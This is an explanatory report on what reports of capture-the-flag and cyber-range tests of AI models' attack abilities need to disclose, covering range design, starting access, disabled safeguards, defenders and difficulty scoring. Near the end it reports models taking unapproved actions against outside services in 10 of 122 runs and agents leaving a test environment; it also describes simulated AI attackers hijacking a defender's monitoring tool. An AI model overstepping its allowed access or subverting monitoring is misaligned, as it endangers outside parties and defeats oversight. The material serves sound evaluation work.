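# What reports of capture-the-flag and cyber-range tests of AI models need to disclose

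## What do these tests measure, and why is the score not enough?

Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges are exercises in breaking into computer systems. People have long used both for training, and AI developers, government institutes and private firms now use them to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a self-contained hacking puzzle that is solved by recovering a hidden string, the flag, from the target. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines in which the attacker must chain many steps to reach an objective, such as copying a protected database.

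The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. It sometimes works with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Private evaluators such as Irregular run their own test suites, university groups build open benchmarks, and developers publish results in the system cards for new models.

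Developers base release decisions partly on such tests. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the top level of the company's own risk scale, and as saying that the company applied its strongest safeguards yet. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *path to astra* describes stricter refusals for accounts the company judges to be higher risk. Governments also act on the results. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest range. After that test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued a public warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The centre advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, according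 to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

### A capture-the-flag task, step by step

Suppose an evaluator builds a website for an imaginary town library. Visitors download leaflets by putting a file name in the web address, but the site doesn't limit which files they can name. A private folder holds a text file containing only `flag{blue-heron-41}`. To solve the task, a player has to notice the flaw and use it to fetch that file.

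A language model by itself only produces text. To do anything else it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes one such setup in detail, a benchmark named DeepRed. The first prompt gives the model the role of a security specialist on an authorised penetration test (a break-in that the owner has ordered), the target's network address and the format of the flag. The model replies with a command, which the scaffold runs on an attacker machine with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. The scaffold returns the output as text, the model reads it and picks its next command, and the loop repeats. In the library task, the model might load the home page, spot the leaflet links, ask for a file outside the leaflet folder, get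 an error, correct the path and receive the line with the flag.

To grade an attempt, a program compares the string the model submits with the right one. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, named this easy grading as the attraction of CTFs and the all-or-nothing result as a drawback, because a model that gets nine tenths of the way scores the same as one that does nothing. Al-Kaswan and colleagues therefore also give partial credit for milestones, such as finding a password or getting a first foothold on the target.

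A run is one attempt by one model, from a fresh start until it succeeds, fails or reaches a limit. The limits vary a great deal. *Capture the Flags* (2026), a benchmark study, gave each model five runs per task, with three guesses at the flag and a budget of 200,000 tokens in each run. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the token budget caps the text a model may process and produce in one run. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* used a budget of 50 million tokens for the harder CTFs, 250 times as much. Under the rules of *AICrypto* (2025), a model may also declare a task unsolvable, which counts as a failure.

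Al-Kaswan and colleagues reset both machines after every run, so that no file or password left over from one run can help the next. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that, without such a reset, one AI model used a different model's earlier progress on a target, which saved time and money.

### What a cyber range adds

Suppose a test simulates an accounting firm with three machines: a receptionist's laptop, a file server and a payroll database. The laptop can connect to the file server, and only the file server can connect to the database. The evaluator gives the model control of the laptop and the objective of copying the payroll table. The model finds a backup script on the laptop that contains a password for the file server. There it finds the database login in an old settings file and can use it to copy the table. This sequence of weaknesses is called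 an attack path. This one is planted, meaning that the designers left the script and the settings file there on purpose. The evaluator can check the result by asking for a figure that appears only in the payroll table, or by inspecting the network to see whether the copy arrived.

No single step here is harder than the library puzzle, but the range is harder because the steps depend on each other and a real version would contain dozens of other files and passwords that lead nowhere. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on isolated tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. Ghanem similarly complained that CTF machines nearly always run Linux, that every machine can reach every other, that false trails are rare, and that hardly any CTFs include the monitoring a company would use to catch an intruder.

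Ranges also simplify real attacks. AISI's ranges at the time of Ghanem's talk assumed that the attacker already had access to the network, so they did not measure how a model would gain it. Ranges are also long, which makes the results depend more on the scaffold. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs of up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulation of a corporate network. These runs relied on context compaction, in which the scaffold condenses the older part of the record so that the model can keep working.

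### Choices the evaluator makes beforehand

The same product can get quite different scores on the same range. One reason is the checkpoint, a saved version of a model. Several checkpoints can carry the same product name, and the one that evaluators see before release need not be the one that customers later use. (Al-Kaswan and colleagues use the word for milestones within a task, which is a separate meaning.)

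Safeguards, the refusal training, classifiers and monitoring that limit what a deployed model will do, matter at least as much. Evaluators often have some of them switched off, because they learn little about whether a model can attack if it refuses to try. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, scaffold and budget. Ghanem described a hands-on version in which a person gives the model hints as it works. This shows how close the model is to a solution, but it isn't the same as the model solving the task alone.

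A model's score can also be compared with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Public CTF competitions already provide something like one, Ghanem noted, because hundreds of players have tried the puzzles. But players also post their solutions online, so these may be in the model's training data.

### Four conclusions from one score

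Readers use a score to draw conclusions about what the model can do at a minimum, what it cannot do, whether it outperforms another model or a person, and what an attacker could do with it in the real world. A report can support one of these conclusions well and another hardly at all.

A test can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the developer Anthropic, completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, and AISI concluded that it was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The low success rate does little to weaken that claim, because one real success shows that such an attack is possible. But the reader must know what the network was like and that the success was real. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined 1,435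 CTF attempts by six models and found a demonstrated exploit behind only 62 to 87% of the recovered flags, depending on the benchmark. Some of the other flags were obtained legitimately, since a model can work out an answer in its reasoning without any visible attack. In other cases the flag was exposed, or the model remembered it.

A claim that a model *cannot* do something is much harder to support than a claim that it can, because a failure can have many causes. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by May a model had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

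The result can also depend on the compute budget. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that the performance of seven models on two ranges rose log-linearly with compute, with no plateau. Each tenfold increase in the budget brought roughly the same gain, so a failure at 10 million tokens is weak evidence that a model would fail at 100 million. The evidence is even weaker when there are few runs, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time will fail five times in a row about one time in six.

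The choice of models limits such claims too. Al-Kaswan and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that "current agents remain limited", after the best of their ten models reached 35% of the milestones on average. But they had excluded any model that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens. Their result is good evidence about fairly cheap models in one scaffold, but it does not cover the strongest models of April 2026, the month AISI reported the Mythos Preview result.

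A fair comparison needs the same conditions on both sides. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives an average success rate on CyScenarioBench of 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can attribute that gap to the models only if they know that both had the same tasks, tools and budget, and enough runs to average out luck. These conditions often differ even within one chart. On The Last Ones, AISI ran Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens but two older models, Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, only up to 10 million, so the three can be compared fairly only up to 10 million. Scoring rules can also change how models rank. When Milner and colleagues counted only flags with a demonstrated attack behind them, every model's score fell by 17 to 23%, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.60 with the old one, where 1 would mean the same order. Comparing models with people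 requires a human baseline, and AISI's baseline of 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate.

What an attacker could do with the model depends on factors mostly outside the test. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI as saying that deployed models have safeguards and monitoring, and that an attacker would still have to get into a network and then avoid or outpace its security team. Those barriers suggest that a test overstates the danger, but it may also understate the danger. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its December results "a floor, not a ceiling". According to Help Net Security, AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, who might well steer them past the places where they get stuck.

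Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. His judgement draws on the security practices that the NCSC commonly encounters, which is evidence that a range cannot provide.

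### "Model X completed a 20-hour network attack"

Imagine this sentence as a headline. Every word of it may be true, and a careful reader would still have to ask:

- **About the network:** How many machines did it have, and what defences were running? Did the designers plant the attack path? Where did the model start, and with what passwords? Was there an active defender, a person or automated agent that detects and responds to the attack while it is under way?
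- **About the 20 hours:** Did people take 20 hours on this network, or did somebody estimate it? How skilled were they, and did they know the network beforehand? The figure refers to human time in any case. The model may have needed one hour or, like GPT-6 Astra in its median successful run on AISI's hardest range, more than 42.
- **About the model:** Which checkpoint was it, and can the public use it? Which safeguards were off? What scaffold and tools did it have, and did anyone give it hints?
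- **About the attempts:** How many runs were there, how many succeeded, and what was the token budget? Did the evaluators leave any runs out? The Jakarta Post reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to solve AISI's range, while Help Net Security gave 15.4 hours for the median run. Both can be correct if the shorter time belongs to one fast run, but a reader who saw only one of the articles would come away with a different picture of the same test.
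- **About the scoring:** Did "completed" mean the final objective or most of the steps towards it? Did anyone read the logs to see how the model got there?

The same headline could describe two very different results. Model X might have succeeded once in 50 runs on the three-machine accounting firm, with both passwords planted and the 20 hours only a designer's guess. Or it might have succeeded in all ten runs on a large network with a security team on watch, where experienced testers had been timed at 20 hours.

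## What must a report say about the simulated network?

A success on a cyber range proves more when the network is harder to break into, and AISI's ranges vary widely in difficulty. The Last Ones has 32 steps spread over about 20 machines in four subnets, which are sections of a network separated by routers or firewalls. Experts arranged its weaknesses into a chain, as AISI says of its early ranges. According to NIST, the range has no active defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. These gaps explain why AISI limits its claim to small, weakly defended networks.

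The layout of Cooling Tower, the industrial range, can make a result easy to misread. An attacker has to get through an office network before reaching any industrial equipment, and Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in that office network. AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview later completed the range. For a range like this, a report should state where each run stopped. To measure industrial skill by itself, evaluators would have to start some runs on the industrial side.

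### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates an imaginary company that does commercially sensitive research. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range. It has a commercial stake in the field, since its *Cyber Ranges for AI* offers such ranges for sale and quotes AISI's thanks for its earlier work.

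The network runs on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and machines. A forest is a self-contained Active Directory installation, and an attacker who takes over one doesn't automatically control the next. Zero Energy has three, for the corporate, management and research parts of the company. Help Net Security lists some of the protections:

- Staff use single sign-on, so one central system handles their logins.
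- Administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work.
- Machines sign or encrypt the traffic between them.
- Endpoint protection, which is automated security software, runs on the machines.

A model starts on a Kali Linux machine connected to the network, but it has no account on that network. It must recover the NT hash of the research domain's built-in Administrator account. An NT hash is the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password. Windows often accepts the hash in place of the password, so anyone who has the Administrator's hash can take control of the domain's Windows machines.

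GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five-hour run in the headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest and cost about $50. AISI wrote that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

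GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, never solved the range, but it is unclear how many times it tried. AISI says that Sol did not solve the range "in any attempt", and Help Net Security writes that it failed every time, but neither statement gives a number. Even three failures would make it very unlikely that Sol is as good as the Astra models, which never failed, but they would not show that Sol can't solve the range. A model that succeeds one time in four will fail three times in a row 42% of the time, but twelve times in a row only 3% of the time. If Sol could succeed one time in four, some of the ability that AISI reported in December already existed in July.

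### Starting access

AISI meant the models to start outside the protected part of the network, break into the outward-facing machines, and work inwards from there. A mistake in the router's settings let a model skip those machines by forging connections that seemed to come from inside the network. The model could then reach internal services and the domain controllers (the servers that hold the accounts and check logins) directly from the Kali machine. AISI's own review did not catch the mistake, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

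Mathur quotes AISI as calling this a position of "assumed compromise", the term security testers use for exercises that begin as if an intruder were already inside. The models still had a lot to do, since they had no passwords, but the result is not evidence that they could have got in from outside. The mistake matters less for the comparison between the models. If all three ran on the same faulty network, GPT-5.6 Sol could have used the same mistake, but it still failed.

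AISI plans to correct the error and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. The difference between the two scores would show how much the first stage matters. Until then, readers can narrow the claim only because AISI disclosed the mistake. If the report had described only the intended design, they would have thought that the models broke in from outside.

### Objective and hints

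The models on Zero Energy received only the objective, but it told them that the network had a research domain, that it ran on Windows and which account to target. A real intruder might have to spend time finding that out. A report should print the objective and any other guidance as the model received them, since even one sentence about which server has a weak password could save a model hours of searching.

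The objective also limits what a success shows. AISI itself calls its objective narrow. Someone with the Administrator's hash could probably go on to copy the company's research or shut down its machines, but the test didn't require models to do either. It also didn't require them to find the valuable files among thousands of unimportant ones, or to keep their access after the company changed its passwords.

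### Planted and unplanted attack paths

A planted attack path guarantees that a range is solvable, so when a model fails on The Last Ones, the cause must be the model or the way the evaluators set it up. Evaluators can also measure partial progress along the path. AISI, for example, found that Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. But designers plant weaknesses they already know about and make sure an attacker can find them, so a model can get a long way by recognising standard mistakes.

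On a range without a planted path, nobody knows beforehand whether there is a way in. Before the Astra models succeeded, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures could equally have meant that nobody could break the network. Diario TI, relying on another site's summary, reports that the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the objective. AISI's own phrase, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, is "no known attack path", which covers only what the designers knew.

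The router error complicates this, because the designers introduced it by accident and it made the attack easier. Real networks seem to be full of such accidents, and finding them seems to be a large part of an attacker's skill, which is a reason to count the models' discovery in their favour. But a single accident in a small test network is little evidence of how often a model would find a comparable one elsewhere.

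Booz Allen, an American consultancy, tested how well models find planted and real flaws in compiled programs without seeing the source code. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, every model scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, while all nine frontier models scored zero on a genuine, unseen flaw in a large production library. But the tests also differed in how much code the models had to search. Booz Allen's *the offensive frontier ai as the attacker* describes the easy test as planted flaws in a small section of code and the difficult test as new flaws in a large one. We therefore cannot tell how much of the drop in scores came from using a real flaw instead of a planted one.

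Irregular found that models can also succeed without planted flaws. The challenges in its FrontierCyber suite use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found several zero-days, which are flaws still unknown to the products' makers. One was in a widely used database system and let an attacker run commands on the server. But some FrontierCyber challenges can be solved with a flaw that is already public, if the model works out how to exploit it in a realistic configuration. Success without planted flaws therefore doesn't mean that the model discovered a new one, and a report should count successes that used new flaws separately from those that used public ones.

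### Patch date and security controls

Software makers regularly publish patches, and attackers can study each one to learn what hole it closes, so an unpatched machine becomes easier to attack over time. The systems in Zero Energy had only patches from before September 2026, and AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI. The network was therefore more than two months behind on patches. The NCSC advises organisations to patch exposed systems within hours.

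Testing on a network that lacks recent patches weakens the result only if the models exploited flaws that those patches fix. If they relied on badly chosen settings or unreported flaws, the same attacks would have worked on a fully patched network. A report can show which was the case by giving the patch date and the test date, and by saying whether any successful run depended on a flaw that already had a fix.

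The same goes for protections that the evaluators switched off. AISI turned off Windows' virtualisation-based security, including Credential Guard, because it worked badly with nested virtualisation (running simulated computers inside others). Credential Guard keeps login secrets in a sealed-off part of a machine's memory, where even an intruder with administrator rights can't easily read them. This would have made it harder to steal a login from one machine and use it on the next. But Credential Guard doesn't protect the account database on a domain controller, which also holds the Administrator's hash, so leaving it on might have blocked only some routes to the objective. Readers need to know which routes the models took to judge how much turning it off mattered.

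In a simpler example from Irregular, GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, and used it to run its own code inside the browser. Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, which normally confines such code. It notes that a complete attack on an ordinary browser would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox. Without that disclosure, a reader might think the model could take over a computer through a web page.

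Some differences from real networks are unrelated to security controls, and they can make a simulated network either easier or harder to attack. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, no real users and none of the old systems that companies accumulate. Cloud-based security tools might have stopped the models. Real users and old systems could have helped them, because users fall for fake emails and old systems often have holes that nobody can patch. Peter Haigh of the NCSC noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

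### Defenders and alerts

Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection but no security operations centre (the team that watches a company's alerts), and no person or AI system responded to the attack. Haigh therefore wrote that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable team. Diario TI reports his view that such attacks would be detectable, though detection helps only if defenders react in time. They would have had some time here, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours.

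If a simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for alerts, a model can try thousands of passwords and scan every machine without lowering its score. A high score on such a range therefore doesn't show whether the model could do the same thing discreetly. Results from Irregular's separate set of 22 shorter tasks give some reason to doubt that it could. GPT-6 Astra's average success was 100% both on attacks in simulated networks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, it scored 52%, compared with Sol's 51%.

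*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when somebody does respond. The study mainly examined whether AI attackers could imitate known hacking groups well enough to mislead investigators, but all 20 experiments included an AI defender. The attacker was always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its prompt described the habits and preferred techniques of one of five state-linked groups, such as Russia's APT28 or North Korea's Lazarus, which is far more guidance than AISI gave on Zero Energy. The defender, either Opus 4.6 or the much smaller alias2-mini, had a 30-minute head start to change passwords and tighten firewall rules, then watched for the intruder and tried to shut it out. The attacker had about five and a half hours.

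Each of the five groups attacked each of two ranges once against each defender. The results were opposite:

| | Enterprise range | Military range |
|---|---|---|
| **Size** | About 20 machines | About 15 machines |
| **Layout** | One company; the paper calls the network flat | Two organisations behind separate firewalls |
| **Outcome of ten experiments** | Ten attacker wins | Nine successful defences, one draw |
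| **Machines taken per experiment** | 2 to 12 | None in nine experiments, 2 in one |

Attackers compromised the larger network but not the smaller one, so the number of machines is a poor guide to difficulty. Balassone and colleagues conclude that only the network's layout determined who won. One of the military experiments supports this conclusion well. The attacker made more than 80,000 password guesses without the defender noticing, but made no progress because of the barriers inside the network.

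The conclusion is still too strong, because the enterprise range also had default passwords on its firewalls and monitoring tools, which attackers used repeatedly. In eight of the ten enterprise experiments, attackers took over Velociraptor, the tool the defender used to monitor and control machines, and sent their own commands through it. Two ranges are too few to separate the effect of the layout from the effect of those passwords.

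The time limit also makes it hard to judge the defenders' effect. In the group's earlier work, an attacker with no opponent needed about 4 hours to take the enterprise range and about 48 hours, over several sessions, to take the military one completely. With five and a half hours, one might expect an attacker to take the first but not finish the second, even without a defender. Balassone and colleagues reply that the attackers on the military range had run out of ideas and were repeating the same scans well before the end. That is reasonable, but the earlier attacker did eventually succeed. Undefended runs with the same model and time limit would have shown what the defenders contributed.

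The defenders seem to have mattered on the enterprise range, even though they always lost. By the paper's counts, attackers took an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 defended and 9.8 when alias2-mini did, a difference that the count of wins and losses doesn't show. The scoring was also not entirely consistent. Under the stated rule, an attack succeeds if it gains control of the domain or takes at least three machines. The paper records a win for an enterprise attacker that took only two firewalls, but a defence against a military attacker that also took two machines, after the defender's session had ended.

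The attackers were also noisy. When they were detected, network scans and failed logins had usually given them away. Detection took between 8 minutes and a little over 2 hours, and in three experiments the defender never noticed the attacker. One defender detected its attacker within 21 minutes but still lost four machines, partly because its own hasty changes caused five incidents. A report on a defended range should therefore say how skilled the defender was and what it could do, because "with active defenders" could describe anything from an experienced team to an error-prone script.

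The study's commercial ties also matter. All four lead authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes both the software that ran the agents and the alias2-mini defender. Another author works for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the networks. *Synthetic APTs* says that in the earlier experiments AI defenders reduced attackers' success *by* 0 to 55%. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, a promotional post by Alias Robotics, says that attackers' success fell *to* between 0 and 55%. If both refer to the same figures, the difference is large, because the first wording means that some defenders had no effect and the second means that attackers failed at least 45% of the time against every defender. The paper is more candid than the advertising, since it reports that the company's own model defended worse than Opus 4.6.

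### Internet access

A model with internet access can download hacking tools and look up published flaws. AISI switched off internet access for Zero Energy, so the models could use only what was on their machine and what they could build. This makes their success more impressive, but it also means a real attacker with a connection might do better.

A report should state whether the models had an internet connection, which sites they could reach and what the instructions allowed, because "internet access" can mean anything from a short list of approved downloads to the entire web. AISI normally leaves the connection on so that models can fetch tools, according to Lupa.cz's *OpenAI přiznala další úniky AI agentů z testovacího prostředí na internet*. In a July 2026 exercise, AISI's instructions were not clear enough about how models could use the connection, and in 10 of 122 runs models took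 unapproved actions against outside services.

### What does "hardened" mean?

Hardening a system means making it more difficult to attack, for example by removing services it doesn't need and switching on protections. There is no agreed threshold for calling a system "hardened", and two reports on GPT-6 Astra seem to contradict each other in how they use the word. Irregular wrote in September 2026 that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In December, AISI reported that the same model had compromised a "hardened enterprise network".

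Both statements can be true. Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges concern particular products, such as a database, a browser component or a phone, while a network gives an attacker many machines, accounts and settings to choose from, and one weak combination may be enough. AISI also did not say "fully", and it reported that Zero Energy lacked Credential Guard, recent patches and anyone to respond to an attack.

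Irregular does not define "fully hardened." The term may refer to FrontierCyber's Elite challenges, none of which either model solved, or to products with every protection turned on, such as a browser with a working sandbox. Those readings would support different conclusions. The difficulty groups do little to show which is meant, because Irregular based them on predicted difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the Hard challenges (39%) than on the Medium ones (30%). In September, the evidence did not justify a company taking Irregular's sentence as reassurance about its own network.

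Journalists can miss the distinction. Mathur's article describes Zero Energy as a "small, weakly defended company network" with stronger controls, which mixes AISI's description of The Last Ones with its description of the harder range. A list of which protections were on, off or absent is much harder to misreport than an adjective like "weakly defended".

According to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026), AISI's researchers said that the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. Anews describes that threshold as the ability to independently develop and carry out new attack strategies against protected targets. Zero Energy clearly counts as protected if single sign-on, encrypted traffic and endpoint software are enough. If a protected target must also have current patches and a team that responds to intruders,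 Zero Energy did not test that ability.

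## How should the difficulty of a task be stated?

Evaluators do not agree on what makes a task "hard". They rate difficulty by the experience a person would need, how human players did in a competition, expert scoring, the number of steps, or the hours an expert would take. Some of these ratings come from watching people attempt the task and others from someone's opinion of it, and a report should state which.

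### Years of experience

AISI sorts its narrow cyber tasks, which are self-contained puzzles much like CTFs, into four tiers according to who could solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a set of 70:

| Tier | Who could typically solve the tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical non-expert** | Someone with a technical background but little security experience, such as a data analyst | 18 |
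| **Apprentice** | Someone with roughly 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| **Practitioner** | Someone with 3–10 years | 19 |
| **Expert** | Someone with 10 years or more | 8 |

Most readers can picture an apprentice, which helps a government explain a result to the public. But the names have no fixed meaning. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, defines an apprentice as someone with less than one year of experience, and it found that models could complete apprentice tasks half the time on average. A reader who applies the newer definition would think that those tasks suited someone with up to three years in the job.

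Years of experience are also only a rough guide to skill, since someone who has tested websites for ten years may be no better than an apprentice at breaking encryption. The top tier is also small. With eight expert tasks, reliably solving one more raises a model's score by 12.5 percentage points. AISI wrote that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks, but its post doesn't give the number of tasks.

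### Competition results

Cybench, a Stanford benchmark from 2024, took its tasks from four public CTF competitions. It rated each task's difficulty by its first-solve time, the time between the task's release and the first correct answer from any team. The competitions had already recorded these times, so nobody had to recruit experts. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* reports that models' success rates on Cybench rose from single digits to almost 100% in about two years.

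Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* (2025) gives several reasons why first-solve times are a misleading measure of difficulty. Teams choose the order in which they attempt the challenges, so they may leave an easy one for hours because it is worth few points or because it is night where they live. Some of the time may be spent running a slow program after a team has worked out how to solve the challenge. Competitions also attract teams of different strengths, so the same solve time in two competitions doesn't indicate the same difficulty. And the fastest of 2,000 teams will usually beat the fastest of 50 on the same challenge.

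Counting how many teams solved a challenge avoids relying on one fast team, but the share of teams that solved it depends on which teams are counted. In March 2025 the training platform Hack The Box held the Cyber Apocalypse competition. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports that 8,129 human teams registered and 3,994 solved at least one challenge. A challenge that 400 teams solved would have a solve rate of about 5% among registered teams and 10% among teams that solved at least one challenge. The same choice affects how good an AI agent looks. The best agent at the event finished in the top 10% of registered teams, or the top 21% of teams that solved at least one challenge.

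Results from human players also depend on the help they had. RAND found that its harder CTFs were very difficult for novices and technical users who had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. With newer AI tools, people without security expertise can now solve all of them. A report should say when its human results were collected and which tools the players could use.

### SOLVE

Irregular designed SOLVE to rate challenges without having people attempt them. A scorer who knows the flaw and the intended solution rates four things from 0 to 10: how hard it is to read the code, to find the vulnerability and to write the exploit, and how much specialist knowledge the solver needs. A formula turns these into an overall score close to the highest of the four, so a challenge with a simple flaw can still score high if the flaw is buried in 50,000 lines of code. Challenges that score below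 4 suit a newcomer to security research, those from 4 to 6.9 an experienced researcher, and those from 7 to 8.9 an expert. Challenges that score 9 or above require top skills.

Irregular compared SOLVE scores with results for 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition. The scores accounted for 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge and 72% of the variation in first-solve time, with both on logarithmic scales. This is a good fit, since even the number of solvers accounted for only 88% of the variation in first-solve time. But Irregular chose the 16 challenges itself, a few were clear outliers, and it gives no figure for how closely two scorers agree. Irregular also says SOLVE is only about as good as the competition's simple labels, from "beginner" to "hard", though unlike the labels, SOLVE shows where the difficulty lies.

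A SOLVE score applies to a challenge exactly as the solver receives it. A hint or access to the source code can change the score, so evaluators need to score the version they gave the model. The scorer must also know the flaw, so nobody can score a challenge that requires an undiscovered flaw. Zero Energy would have this problem, since AISI knew of no attack path through it.

SOLVE measures difficulty for people, and Irregular isn't sure that the same things are hard for models. A difference might explain why GPT-6 Astra did better on FrontierCyber's Hard challenges than on its Medium ones, though Irregular's predictions may have been inaccurate.

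### SOLVE+

SOLVE+ extends the method to whole attacks. The authors of a test divide the attack into steps and rate each step for five abilities: finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits, gathering information, avoiding detection and manipulating people. They combine the five ratings, c1 to c5, with this formula:

`step score = ln(e^c1 + e^c2 + e^c3 + e^c4 + e^c5 − 4)`

Since each rating is an exponent, the highest one dominates. Subtracting 4 stops abilities with a rating of zero from adding to the score. A step with a rating of 3.0 for writing exploits and 1.9 for avoiding detection scores 3.2, and a step with two ratings of 3.0 scores 3.7. The authors then combine the steps in the same way and add one fifth of a separate rating for planning:

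`scenario score = planning / 5 + ln(e^s1 + e^s2 + … + e^sn − (n − 1))`

Here s1 to sn are the scores of the n steps.

Irregular applied SOLVE+ to a ten-step imitation of attacks by APT29, a hacking group that many attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step scored 3.4, so a newcomer could supposedly manage any single step. The whole attack scored 5.4, in the band for experienced researchers, with 0.84 of that coming from its planning rating of 4.2. It makes sense that the whole attack is harder than any one step because, as Irregular notes, errors can build up over a long attack.

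But the total also depends on how the authors divide the attack into steps. Under the formula, doubling the number of equally hard steps adds about 0.7 points. Two steps scored 3.4 each combine to 4.1, which moves the attack from the easy band to the medium one even before planning is counted. Irregular calls the scale subjective and has a second person review each set of scores. An earlier version of its *Introducing SOLVE+* warned that the single score "may be misleading" and recommended looking at the separate abilities. A report that uses SOLVE+ should give the scores for each step as well as the total.

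### Number of steps

A plain count of steps depends even more on how someone divides the attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* groups the 32 steps of The Last Ones into nine milestones. A model with a 95% chance of getting through each stage would complete 32 stages 19% of the time and nine stages 63% of the time. The Last Ones is the same network under either count, so the number of stages means little unless readers know how hard each one is.

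Steps also differ a great deal in difficulty. AISI reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. Readers cannot tell from step counts alone whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or was unable to keep a long plan going. A report should therefore state where models stop and describe what the next step requires.

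### Expert time

Hours of expert time can describe both a small puzzle and a large network, so evaluators often use them to follow progress over several years. They either time experts on the task or ask experts how long it would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that AISI timed people on over a third of its narrow tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI says these estimates may be too high or too low.

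Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. AISI has few human timings for those six, so the evidence is weakest for the tasks that matter most when testing the newest models. A report can show this by marking each task as timed or estimated, or at least by giving the share of timed tasks at each length.

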